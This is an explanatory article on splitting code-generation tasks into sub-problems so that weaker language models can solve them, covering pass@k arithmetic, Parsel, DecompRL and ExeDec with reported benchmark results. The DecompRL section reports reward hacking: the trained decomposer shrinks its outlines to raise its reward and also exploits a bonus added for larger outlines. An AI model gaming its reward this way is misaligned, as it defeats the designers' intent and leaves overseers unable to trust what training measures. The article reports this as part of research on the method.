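# Splitting Code-Generation Tasks into Simpler Sub-Problems so that Weaker Models Can Solve Them

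## What splitting a coding task changes for the model

Decomposition, in programming, means splitting a task into sub-problems whose solutions combine to solve the whole. Programmers have long worked this way, and the practice also works with large language models. A model that cannot write a complete program in one attempt may still write each piece correctly, and sometimes a smaller, cheaper model can write the pieces too.

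The KWIC ("key word in context") index is a small program that reads a list of lines and prints every rotation of every line in alphabetical order. Given the line "the quick fox", it prints "fox the quick", "quick fox the" and "the quick fox". A programmer can ask a model for the whole program at once, or for five functions: one to read the lines, one to make the rotations, one to sort them, one to print them, and a main function that calls the other four in turn. Each function does little, and the programmer can test it alone, for example by checking that the rotation function turns one three-word line into three lines.

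The decomposer, or planner, is the person, program or model that chooses these five functions. The solver, or worker, is the model that writes one of the functions. A single model can fill both roles.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1971 Niklaus Wirth described stepwise refinement, in which a programmer starts with one broad instruction and repeatedly breaks it into more detailed ones until the programming language can express them directly. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the source of the KWIC example, Parnas asked where to divide a system into parts.

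Two papers from 2022 applied the idea to prompting. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which the model first lists easier sub-problems and then solves them in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. On a test that turns commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on long commands from 16.2% to 99.7%. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a freer structure, in which a decomposer writes a short program of sub-tasks and sends each one to its own handler, which may be another prompt, a trained model or ordinary software such as a search engine.

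### How hard a task is for a given model

A language model samples its output, so the same request can yield a different program each time. A model's success probability on a task is the chance that one sampled program is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples for Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI: 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple cipher.

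In *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues (2024) define generation complexity as one divided by the success probability. This is the average number of samples a model needs to produce one correct solution, which is about 1.1, 6 and 200 for the three Codex problems.

Published results more often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs is correct. For a single problem with success probability p, the chance of at least one success in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so 100 samples give Codex about a 39% chance on the cipher. Nobody knows p exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore draw n = 200 samples per problem, count the c correct ones and compute

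pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the 200 include no correct one. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

The second figure assumes that something can pick out the correct program among the hundred, and much of the benefit of repeated sampling depends on this selection. Chen and colleagues report that a version of Codex with further training solved 77.5% of problems when the benchmark's own tests were used to choose among 100 samples, but 44.5% when the sample with the highest average probability under the model was chosen.

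A task's required capability is that of the weakest model that reaches a stated success rate on it within a stated budget. A larger budget lowers this requirement, since a weak model with 200 attempts may match a better one with a single attempt. Splitting the task can also lower it, if a weak model is unlikely to write the whole program correctly but likely to write each piece correctly.

### Five functions, with and without a test for each

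Suppose a model writes each of the five KWIC functions correctly half the time, independently of the others. The whole program is then correct with probability (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. Each try contains five functions, so the model writes an average of 160 function bodies to get one working program.

If each function has its own test, the model can rewrite it until it passes and then move on to the next. Each of the five functions takes two attempts on average, so the model needs to write about 10 function bodies in total. Such a test is a step check, meaning a test, proof checker or vote that accepts or rejects the solution of one sub-problem before the next one uses it. Because the model keeps each function that passes, the attempts for the five functions add up instead of multiplying, as they do when one bad function means discarding four good ones.

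| Chance that each function is correct | Chance that the whole program is correct | Bodies written, testing only the whole | Bodies written, testing each function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all five | 0.59 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 for all five | 1 in 32 | 160 | 10 |
| 0.2 for all five | 1 in 3,125 | 15,625 | 25 |
| 0.5 for four, 0.001 for one | 1 in 16,000 | 80,000 | 1,008 |

Splitting a task helps a weak model a great deal but a strong model only a little. The assumed rate of one half is fairly close to what early models achieved. Chen and colleagues built artificial tasks by chaining simple text operations, such as converting a string to lowercase, and Codex's pass rate fell by a factor of two to three with each added operation.

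The count of 10 leaves out the work of writing the five tests, and it no longer holds if a test lets a wrong function through. When only the finished program has a test, recombination (building many candidate programs by mixing separately written versions of their functions) can recover part of the saving.

In the last row of the table, splitting still reduces the number of bodies by a factor of about 80, but almost all of the 1,008 bodies are attempts at one function. If that function's success probability drops to one in a million, the split program needs about a million bodies, which for most purposes is as useless as the 80 million that the unsplit program needs. If the probability is zero, no number of attempts is enough. The model must therefore be capable of writing the hardest function, however easy the other four become.

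The solution is to split that function too. If the model struggles with sorting, but three helper functions that it gets right half the time can replace the sorting function, the whole program again needs about 14 function bodies. In 2022, for example, Khot and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was poor at naming the letter at a given position in a word, even with many examples in its prompt. They split this sub-task into one prompt that listed the letters with their positions and another that picked the right entry. Accuracy was then close to 100% on a task that joins such letters from several words. In a second experiment, the older davinci-001, which could not reverse long lists of words, came close to its successor's performance when each list was halved repeatedly until the pieces were short enough.

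Models still fail at some parts because they make the same mistake every time. *LEAD* (2026) compares two puzzles that models worked through one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini erred on at most 8% of attempts at any step, on puzzles of up to 12 discs. In Checkers Jumping, most steps were nearly free of error, but at a few of them o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on the larger puzzles, as was the newer GPT-5.2 on the largest. Taking the majority of several answers did not help at those steps because the wrong answers agreed with one another. The hard steps differed from model to model, so a different model might get past them. These steps were puzzle moves rather than functions in a program, but a program split into parts also can't succeed more often than its hardest part does.

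### Finding the split, solving the hardest part, joining the results

So far, the five functions were given, and they were sure to work together once each was correct, but neither is true in general. Splitting a task works only if somebody finds a good split, the solver can manage the hardest part, and the parts fit together.

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) models the accuracy of a split task as the probability of splitting it correctly, times the probability of merging the results correctly, times the product of the success probabilities of the parts. Because that last product can't exceed one, splitting can improve accuracy only if the first two probabilities, multiplied together, exceed the probability of solving the task directly. For example, if a model solves a task directly 60% of the time, finds a valid split 80% of the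 time and merges correctly 70% of the time, splitting lowers its accuracy to 56% even if it solves every part. The formula assumes one attempt at each stage. Checking each step and retrying failures moves the product for the parts closer to one, but doesn't fix a bad split.

A weaker solver may need a stronger model to split the task for it. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a numbered plan and another, or the same model, turned it into code. Qwen3-4B, a small four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, solved 24.6% of 175 recent problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark with no plan, 25.0% with its own plan, and 50.1% with a plan from GPT-5.6-Sol, a far stronger OpenAI model. On a second benchmark, Code2Bench, using its own plan lowered its score from 24.9% to 22.6%.

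These plans were ordered steps for a single program, and the steps were not solved or tested separately. The plans described the main data structures and operations, so GPT-5.6-Sol had probably done much of the hard thinking before the small model began. Planning was still demanding, and a plan from a weaker model can make the coder's results worse. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, dropped from 58.3% to 50.9% on LiveCodeBench when it followed plans from the older Qwen3.5-27B.

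Repairs to existing software show a similar pattern. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. The model resolved 42.8% of them without a plan. Using its own plan added 5.4 percentage points, and using one from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 15. Khot and colleagues had already found in 2022 that only models the size of GPT-3 reliably produced a split in the required format, so they kept those as decomposers and let much smaller models answer the sub-questions.

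A model can get every part right and still fail when it joins them. Zhou and colleagues asked code-davinci-002 to join the last letters of up to 12 words. At 12 words, least-to-most prompting reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for a prompt that had the model reason step by step without splitting the list. In most of the remaining errors, the model dropped or added a letter as it attached the next one to the string. Very few errors were wrong letters.

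A harder example is writing loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop and are used in program verification to prove things about programs. An invariant must satisfy three conditions at once. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) reports an experiment in which models tried to satisfy the conditions one at a time and then combine the answers. A Mistral model met all three conditions separately on 16 problems but solved only 9 when it had to combine them. Across the experiment, this method solved at most 8% of the problems, while an earlier approach that gave the model instructions for the undivided problem solved 49%.

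Where the cuts run has a lot to do with how well parts fit. The five KWIC functions above follow the order of processing, and Parnas argued against exactly that split. In his version of it, the parts share tables of packed characters, so a change to the way the program stores its lines means a change to every part. In his alternative, one module alone knows how the lines are stored, and the others ask it for a given character of a given word. Parnas called this information hiding. The interface, meaning what each part must know about the others, shrinks to a few function names and the types of their inputs. For a language model, a small interface also means less to fit into its context, the text it has in view when it writes its answer. (Whether the parts share one prompt or get separate ones has an effect of its own.)

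Recent coding agents, models that edit files and run commands by themselves, still have trouble with interfaces. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two agents one feature each to write in the same code, where the features were compatible in principle but touched overlapping lines. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that wrote both features. By November 2026 the models had improved, but *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports that a single agent still did better than a pair in all seven combinations of model and agent software. Letting the agents exchange messages helped only slightly. Having them work one after the other, or agree explicitly on who owned what, closed much of the gap.

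Both benchmarks deliberately include the conflict, so they are a poor guide to how often it arises. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) looked for changes that pass their tests alone but fail once merged. This happened in 97% of runs on tasks built to provoke it, which used code from the web framework Django, but in only 1 of 834 runs on pairs of changes that Django's developers had actually merged. The developers had reviewed those changes and may have removed most such conflicts beforehand. A message describing the other agent's finished change rescued 82% of the runs on the constructed tasks, so much of the trouble came from missing information.

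### Four questions to ask of any split

Either people or a model can split the task. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that when people fix the sub-problems in advance, the model doesn't have to plan and its results vary less, but the structure can't adapt to a particular input. When a model splits each task afresh, the result also depends on how well it does so.

Who solves the parts? It may be the decomposer itself, a cheaper model, or ordinary software for the steps that need exact calculation.

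The fall from 160 function bodies to 10 came entirely from testing each function on its own before the next one used it, and many systems have no such tests.

Whether splitting a task looks worthwhile can depend on the choice of single-model baseline, in which one model gets the whole task, at equal cost where possible. Plans from GPT-5.6-Sol doubled the number of problems Qwen3-4B solved compared with Qwen3-4B working alone. But GPT-5.6-Sol working alone, with no plan, solved 65.7% of the same problems, almost 16 points more than the pair. The pair makes sense only if the strong model's plan and the small model's code together cost enough less than the strong model's code to make up for the lower solve rate.

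## Parsel and DecompRL: writing functions separately and recombining them

When only the finished program has a test, a model can write several versions of each function, and ordinary software can try different combinations until one complete program passes. Stanford's Parsel applied this idea to language models in 2022. Meta's DecompRL trained models specifically for this approach in July 2026.

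### How Parsel builds a program

Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Parsel*, start from a problem stated in English. A language model writes a plan, also in English, and then translates the plan into an outline. The outline lists the functions the program needs, each with a name, its inputs and a one-sentence description. Indentation shows which function calls which, and a line with an arrow is a test. An outline for the KWIC program could look like this:

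```
kwic(text): return every rotation of every line, in alphabetical order
"quick fox" -> "fox quick\nquick fox"
    read_lines(text): split the text into a list of lines
    rotate(lines): list every rotation of every line
    ["a b"] -> ["a b", "b a"]
    sort_lines(lines): put the lines in alphabetical order
    ["b a", "a b"] -> ["a b", "b a"]
    format_lines(lines): join the lines into one text
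```

Next, a code-writing model produces several versions of each function. The prompt for a function contains its description and the names and descriptions of the functions it may call, but not their code. It presents these functions as if they already existed and only needed importing. Any version of `kwic` should therefore work with any version of `rotate`, as long as both match their descriptions.

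In the last step, Parsel searches for a combination of versions that passes the tests. Four versions of each of the five functions give 4^5 = 1,024 possible programs, but Parsel rarely needs to try them all. `rotate` and `sort_lines` each have their own test and call no other function, so Parsel can run the four versions of each, keep one that passes and discard the rest. `read_lines` and `format_lines` have no tests, so Parsel can only check them through the test on `kwic`, and it has to try versions of all three functions together. That makes 4^3 = 64 combinations, plus four versions each of `rotate` and `sort_lines`, or at most 72 candidates.

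To find such groups in any outline, Parsel draws an arrow from each function to the functions it calls, and another from each untested function back to its caller. Functions that can all reach one another by following arrows form one group, which graph theory calls a strongly connected component. Two functions that call each other are also in the same group, because neither can run without the other. Parsel starts with the groups that depend on no others and works upward, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, not the program. If only the top function has a test, however, the whole program is one group. Parsel then tries combinations until one passes or it reaches a limit. Zelikman and colleagues set this limit at 100,000 per outline on competition problems.

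Testing every function still doesn't fix a bad outline. *Parsel* includes an exercise that Codex apparently could not solve directly. The task is to choose where to build airports so that all the cities are connected as cheaply as possible, given the price of a road between any two cities and of an airport in each. Any two cities with airports count as connected. The outline adds an imaginary city, the sky, and joins it to each real city at the price of that city's airport. It then finds the cheapest network that connects all the cities, including the sky, and returns the cities joined to the sky, or none if only one is.

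The generated code comes with tests for all four functions, but the method is wrong. For example, if a road between two cities costs 3 and an airport in each city costs 2, the cheapest answer is the road alone. But the program requires the network to reach the sky as well, so it compares two airports at 4 with a road and an airport at 5, and builds both airports. None of the tests includes such a case.

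### The arithmetic of recombination

Suppose again that a model writes each of the five KWIC functions correctly half the time, independently of the others, and that only the finished program has a test. If the model writes four versions of each function, the chance that at least one version of a given function is correct is 1 − (1/2)^4, or 94%. The chance that all five functions have a correct version is 0.94^5, or 72%, and in that case some combination of the versions is a correct program. If the model spends the same effort on four whole programs, each is correct with probability 1/32, and the chance that at least one works is 12%.

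In general, for n functions with success probability p and k versions of each, the two chances are

recombined: (1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

whole programs: 1 − (1 − p^n)^k.

| Versions of each function | Function bodies written | Some combination is correct | Some whole program is correct | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 24% | 6% | 32 |
| 4 | 20 | 72% | 12% | 1,024 |
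| 8 | 40 | 98% | 22% | 32,768 |

If the model keeps adding one version of every function until it has a correct version of each, it writes about 19 function bodies on average. It needs 160 without recombination and 10 with a test for every function. Recombination therefore saves most of the writing that those tests would save, but the computer has to run far more programs. Recombination doesn't help if the model writes only one version of each function.

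Recombination helps little when the model rarely writes one of the functions correctly. If the model gets four functions right half the time and the fifth once in a thousand attempts, writing four versions of each gives a 0.3% chance that some combination is a correct program. This calculation assumes that the versions of a function succeed or fail independently, which is false when a model makes the same mistake every time.

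The tests matter more, too, because the search gives a wrong program so many chances to slip through. A test suite that passes one wrong program in a thousand is good enough for choosing among four candidates, but in a search through 1,024 it will let through about one. (Where there are no tests at all, FunCoder, a system from 2024, compares the outputs of the different versions instead.)

### What Parsel achieved

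The main experiment used the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark that also has easier introductory and interview levels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, wrote the plans, and Codex translated them into outlines and wrote the functions. With eight outlines per problem and sixteen versions of each function, the system solved 25.5% of the competition problems. The best earlier result from sampling whole programs, with Codex or DeepMind's AlphaCode, was 14.5%.

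Zelikman and colleagues also gave the same plans to Codex and asked for sixteen complete Python programs per plan, to roughly match the amount of code generated with Parsel. These programs solved only 6% of 100 randomly chosen problems, all of which Parsel had also solved, so the plans alone can't explain the improvement. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of recombination from that of the outline format, because the Python programs had neither. Two other observations suggest that recombination helped. The solve rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of combinations tested doubled. And on OpenAI's chained text operations, swapping parts between two programs eventually solved more tasks than sixteen separate programs from Codex.

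On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions, the gain was smaller. GPT-4 wrote its own tests, and the system chose the program that did best on them. GPT-4 with Parsel solved 85.1% of the problems, while GPT-4 alone, with the same tests and a similar number of samples, solved 81.1%, a difference of six or seven problems. GPT-4's published score for a single attempt without tests was 67%, so most of the improvement over that score came from generating tests and using them to choose among programs.

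Parsel's advantage was larger when a problem counted as solved if any candidate was correct. By that measure, Parsel solved 91.5% of problems using up to eight outlines with eight versions of each function, compared with 82.3% for 64 whole programs. The problems that GPT-4 could solve only with Parsel needed 4.2 functions on average, compared with 2.8 for those it could also solve alone. Splitting also caused a few failures. For a function that converts a number to binary, the outlines often included a helper function meant to change the caller's number in place, which Python doesn't allow for integers.

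Most of Parsel's failures on competition problems probably come from the outlines. One of the researchers, an experienced competitive programmer, wrote outlines for ten randomly selected problems and solved five of them in six hours. GPT-3's outlines solved two of the ten, with eight attempts at each. The comparison somewhat favors the programmer, who could revise an outline after seeing it fail and also wrote tests for the inner functions. Adding tests was one of the most effective ways to get a working program, more effective than clarifying the descriptions.

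The programmer's outlines also contain a good deal of the solution. One problem is to count the ways to color an n-by-m grid with two colors so that every cell has at most one neighbor of its own color. The outline gives the answer as 2(F(n) + F(m) − 1), where F is the Fibonacci sequence, and leaves the model to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, which almost any code-writing model can do. The programmer had already done the hard part, which was finding the formula.

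The method failed when a weaker model did every step. CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, solved none of 25 randomly chosen competition problems in the same configuration. At Codex's success rate, it would have solved about six. CodeGen may have been unable to write the outlines, the functions or both.

### How DecompRL trains a model to split

Codex learned the Parsel outline format only from three examples in its prompt. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes programs, receives a reward when they pass the tests, and becomes more likely to write whatever earned a reward. Its outlines consist of Python function headers with type annotations and descriptions. A prompt shows one example, in which three functions count the out-of-order pairs in a list using a modified merge sort, and asks the model to split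 a new problem the same way. The model then receives a separate prompt for each function, containing the problem, the whole outline and the header to fill in.

A model that writes a whole program produces each function with the earlier ones in view. If D is the outline and I₁ to Iₙ are the function bodies, the probability of a particular program is

P(D) · P(I₁ | D) · P(I₂ | D, I₁) · … · P(Iₙ | D, I₁, …, Iₙ₋₁),

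where the bar means "given". DecompRL replaces this with

P(D) · P(I₁ | D) · P(I₂ | D) · … · P(Iₙ | D).

The functions are now conditionally independent given the outline, so what the model writes for one function doesn't affect what it writes for the others. This makes a single program less likely to work, because the model can't adapt a function to the code it wrote for the others, and the outline has to specify everything about one function that another depends on. But every combination of versions is a valid sample from the model. With six functions and eight versions of each, 49 model calls (one for the outline and 48 for the functions) produce 8^6 = 262,144 programs.

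Decugis and colleagues checked whether versions are interchangeable by running all the combinations for 20 outlines that had produced at least one success. For 17 outlines, the results exactly fitted a simple rule: each version is either right or wrong, and a program passes if all its functions are right. Across all 20, the rule predicted that 893 programs would pass, and 859 of them did. However, these outlines were not hard, since 62% of all the combinations passed. The check also doesn't establish that a model's second attempt at a difficult function is independent of its first.

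The training uses two copies of the same model, one as decomposer and one as solver. If both learn at once, each has to adapt to changes in the other, and in the experiments the outputs soon lost their variety. Decugis and colleagues therefore train the decomposer for 30,000 steps and then the solver for 30,000 steps, keeping the other copy fixed each time. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, another 2026 paper, also trains a decomposer against a frozen solver. For each problem the decomposer writes eight outlines of up to six functions, the solver writes eight versions of each function, and the system tests 512 randomly chosen combinations.

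A test result applies to the whole program, so the system has to work out how much each function contributed. The credit for a version of a function is the average score of all the tested programs minus the average score of those that don't use that version. Suppose there are two versions of `rotate` and two of `sort_lines`, and only the two programs with the first `rotate` pass. The average score is 0.5. Without the programs that use the first `rotate`, the average drops to 0, so that version gets a credit of 0.5. Without those that use the second `rotate`, it rises to 1, so that version gets −0.5. Leaving out either version of `sort_lines` doesn't change the average, so both get zero. The decomposer's outlines get credit in the same way.

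DecompRL doesn't actually use the average, which would favor outlines that work reliably on easy problems. If a share p of the programs pass, the score is

β · log(p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is a small number, set to 0.07 for one of the models. The score is then about 0.52 when one program in a thousand passes, 0.68 for one in a hundred, 0.84 for one in ten and 1 when all of them do. Going from one success in a thousand to one in a hundred is worth as much as going from one in ten to complete success. This rewards the model for finding any solution at all to a hard problem, which is what a large search needs.

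Even so, the outlines shrink as training goes on. Each additional function is another place where two independently written pieces may not fit, so the decomposer can often raise its reward by using fewer. With a single function left, the method would be the same as writing the whole program at once. Decugis and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. They tried paying a bonus for larger outlines, and the model exploited that too. (*DecompRL* contradicts itself on whether a lower β slows the shrinking or speeds it up.)

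The shrinking works against the purpose of the method. In experiments with versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (2024), the average size of a version's outlines predicted its success rate with 100 outlines per problem, but its success rate with 10 did not. Versions that wrote larger outlines gained more from additional outlines.

However, a large outline can be needlessly complicated. One problem asks for the smallest number that is at least n and has only ones in its binary form, such as 7 for n = 5. A two-line loop solves it, but the trained model wrote an outline with six functions, including two with nearly the same name, one that the solution doesn't need, and one that the model described as a placeholder for additional logic. The outline still led to correct programs.

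As with Parsel, how the problem is split seems to matter more than how the individual functions are written. When Decugis and colleagues skipped training the solver in an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the results at ten attempts were no worse.

### Solve rates and costs

The main comparison uses Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba model from 2024, on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench. Each method can generate the same number of tokens (word fragments) per problem, and a problem counts as solved if any of the programs is correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning here means GRPO, a common method that reinforces programs that score above their group's average. A variant rewards the model if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which keeps its programs more varied.

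| Tokens per problem | No training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reward for any success in eight | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 500,000 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

DecompRL does much worse with a small token budget, because one outline with all its functions takes about 4,000 tokens, so 5,000 tokens allow little more than one attempt. It takes the lead at around 50,000 tokens. At 500,000, it solves about 11 more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning and about six more than the eight-attempt variant.

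For the same number of tokens, DecompRL can require running far more programs than the model with ordinary training. With 500,000 tokens, the model with ordinary training writes about 900 programs. DecompRL writes about 125 outlines with their functions and tests up to 4,096 combinations of functions per outline, or up to about half a million programs in total. The tests also have to be good enough to pick out a correct program.

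Decugis and colleagues also measured the time for 512 candidate programs during training. Sampling them whole took 198,000 tokens, while recombination took 4,000, which cut generation time from 2,100 seconds to 42. Running the programs took 11,878 seconds with either method, so if nothing runs in parallel, the total falls only from about 14,000 seconds to 11,900. With eight GPUs and 128 parallel test runs, DecompRL was 3.6 times as fast. With 72 GPUs and the same number of test runs, it was only 1.3 times as fast, because testing was already the bottleneck. The method is therefore most useful where CPUs are plentiful and GPUs are scarce. Each training run with the 7B model also takes two to three days on 80 H100 GPUs.

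*DecompRL* doesn't compare the small model with a much stronger one, so it doesn't show whether half a million tokens from Qwen 2.5 7B are cheaper than one answer from a frontier model. Decugis and colleagues recommend DecompRL mainly for solving hard problems, so that the solutions can be used to train a model that writes whole programs. They consider ordinary reinforcement learning more efficient when the starting model is already good.

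### What the modular format costs

Models without special training usually do worse when they have to write functions separately. With about 4,000 tokens per problem, Qwen 2.5 7B without such training solved 14.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems in the ordinary way and 11.0% in the modular format. DecompRL's training raised the modular result to 18.0%, but ordinary reinforcement learning reached 29% with 5,000 tokens.

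Llama 3.1 8B lost more from the switch to the modular format. Its solve rate on the 117 validation problems of CodeContests, a set of competition problems from DeepMind, fell from 26.6% to 14.5%, a loss of about 14 problems. Both formats had the same token budget, enough for 316 whole programs or ten outlines with all their functions. Recombination produced thousands of extra candidates but didn't make up for the difference.

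Decugis and colleagues call this loss a format tax and attribute it to the models' training. Only 65% of the solutions in the CodeContests training set define any functions, and developers have heavily tuned chat models to answer a programming problem with one complete program. The loss especially affects easy problems. On the easy part of LiveCodeBench, Qwen 2.5 7B did worse after DecompRL's training than before it, because a model that can already write the whole program gains nothing from splitting it up and is still hampered by the unfamiliar format.

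The loss has at least two possible causes. The model may be bad at writing in a modular style, or the functions may not fit together because the model wrote each one without seeing the others. An earlier experiment bears on the first cause. In *CodeChain*, Le, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to outline its functions and then write all of them in a single answer, so the model could see the earlier functions as it wrote each new one. Its pass@1 on APPS validation problems still fell, from 26.0% to 22.4%.

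Modular code then proved easier to improve. Le and colleagues collected the functions from 20 programs per problem, kept those from programs that passed the public tests, grouped similar functions and showed the model a typical one from each group. In the next round, GPT-3.5 solved 35.1%, compared with 27.7% when it wrote in the ordinary style and saw typical whole programs that had passed the same tests. Modular code had scored 3.6 points lower than ordinary code at first, but it scored 7.4 points higher once the model could reuse functions.

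Writing each function without seeing the others can reduce accuracy much more, especially when the functions share data. *ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 300 Python classes. A class combines data with functions, called methods, that can all read and change that data. These classes averaged about nine methods each. The models got between 27.9% and 45.6% of the classes right when they wrote the whole class at once. When they wrote each method separately from a skeleton of names and descriptions, the success rate fell as low as 1.3%.

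Most functions in the competition programs that Parsel and DecompRL solve take an input and return a result, which makes them easier to write separately than the methods of a class. DecompRL's prompt also instructs the decomposer to pass any shared data between functions explicitly and to describe it. In a class, one method may store a date as text while another reads it as a number, and the skeleton doesn't prevent this. Weaker models in the same study gained up to 9.4 points over writing the whole class at once when they wrote one method at a time, starting with those that the others depend on, with the finished code in view. Splitting the class therefore helped them as long as they could see what they had already written. But writing methods this way rules out free recombination, because a method written to suit one version of its neighbor may not suit another.

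### Does modular code help in itself?

Parsel's and DecompRL's gains come from searching and testing, and dividing a program into functions may help a model only by making this search possible. Kang, Seo and Kim (2024) examined this in *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*, using example programs in the prompt. Earlier work had found that models write better code after seeing modular examples, but GPT-3.5 had rewritten those examples and might have improved them in other ways.

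Kang and colleagues separated the two effects. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite solutions in modular form, and then human programmers replaced each function call with the function's code. The two versions of each solution differed only in modularity. On CodeContests, four of five models had higher pass@1 with the non-modular examples than with the modular ones, including Code Llama 34B (5.6% against 3.4%) and, by a small margin, GPT-4o-mini. The modular examples were better for DeepSeekCoder 33B, and slightly better for both models tested on APPS.

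They also scored each example's modularity by comparing its number of functions with the number expected from its branching structure. More modular examples were associated with slightly worse results, with correlations of −0.34 for Code Llama 7B and −0.21 for DeepSeekCoder 6.7B. Models fine-tuned (trained further) on modular solutions also did somewhat worse than those fine-tuned on non-modular ones. All of these models were small or are now old, and none wrote its functions separately, so the results apply to modular style and not to recombination.

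Other studies are more favorable. *MoTCoder* (2023) fine-tuned a model on modular solutions and reports that finer splits help on complex problems. *MoT* (2025) organizes a model's reasoning as a hierarchy of modules before it writes code, and reports better results than other prompting methods on eight benchmarks. A survey, *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), concludes that modular prompts can outperform other structured prompts on some benchmarks, including with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These comparisons are between different ways of planning, so part of the benefit may come from the extra reasoning that a modular prompt elicits. *MoT* leaves the question of how to avoid splitting too finely to future work.

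The largest gains from writing functions one at a time came when each function had its own tests. In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) had eight models write 100 Python classes method by method, in order of dependency. The system tested each method once it was written, and the model could make up to three repairs before moving on. This raised the share of classes solved by 12 to 26 percentage points over the best of three methods without tests, to as much as 71%. The models averaged less than one repair per method. Two of the three baselines also split the class into methods, but none included tests or repairs, so much of the gain probably comes from those rather than from the split.

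## ExeDec and SAD: choosing sub-problems the solver can handle

The outlines in Parsel and DecompRL describe each function in words. In programming by example, the user supplies only a few inputs and their expected outputs, and the system has to infer the program. Given the pairs "John Smith" → "J. Smith" and "Ada Lovelace" → "A. Lovelace", it should produce a program that shortens first names to initials. Flash Fill in Microsoft Excel works this way, completing a column after the user has typed a few entries.

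A few examples rarely fit only one program. The two pairs above fit both a program that keeps the second word and one that keeps the last word, but these return different outputs for "Mary Ann Evans". Researchers therefore often hold back one example and count a task as solved only if the program also gets that example right.

Many systems write the program in a small special-purpose language. The language for DeepCoder, a common set of list-processing tasks, has operations such as `Map`, which applies the same arithmetic to every element of a list, `Filter`, which keeps the elements that meet a condition, and `ZipWith`, which combines two lists element by element. Researchers generate the tasks by running random programs on random lists, so each task has a known correct program, called the reference program.

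### The ExeDec loop

Shi, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *ExeDec*, split such tasks with two small neural networks trained from scratch. The decomposer predicts the next intermediate result, called a subgoal, and the solver writes one line of code that should produce it. Suppose the task is to turn [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. One correct program subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive ones and doubles them. The loop then runs as follows:

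1. The decomposer reads the input and the output and predicts the subgoal [7, −1, 2, −2, −1].
2. The solver reads the input and the subgoal and writes `Map (-2)`.
3. Ordinary software runs this line and stores its actual output as a new variable, which later lines can use.
4. The output isn't [14, 4] yet, so the loop starts again. The next subgoal is [7, 2], for which the solver writes `Filter (>0)`, and the last is [14, 4], for which it writes `Map (*2)`.

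(DeepCoder has no operation that subtracts 2, so a program would have to subtract 1 twice.) A real task has several examples, so the decomposer predicts one list for each, and the same line of code has to work for every example.

For list tasks, the loop never checks whether a line's output matches its subgoal, so a line that misses the subgoal stays in the program and uses up one of a limited number of steps. Only the final output has to match the examples. To compensate, the system keeps ten partial programs at once and drops those that crash or duplicate another.

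Shi and colleagues trained the two networks on the reference programs, which they ran line by line to get the correct subgoals. They tested ExeDec on list-processing tasks and on RobustFill, a set of text-editing tasks in which a program builds its output from left to right. Some test programs resembled those in training, while others were longer or combined operations in ways not seen in training.

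| Method | Text, familiar programs | Text, unfamiliar programs | Lists, familiar programs | Lists, unfamiliar programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program at once | 90.9% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 5.7% |
| One line at a time, no subgoals | 94.9% | 80.2% | 64.7% | 18.1% |
| ExeDec | 95.5% | 87.0% | 61.2% | 23.1% |

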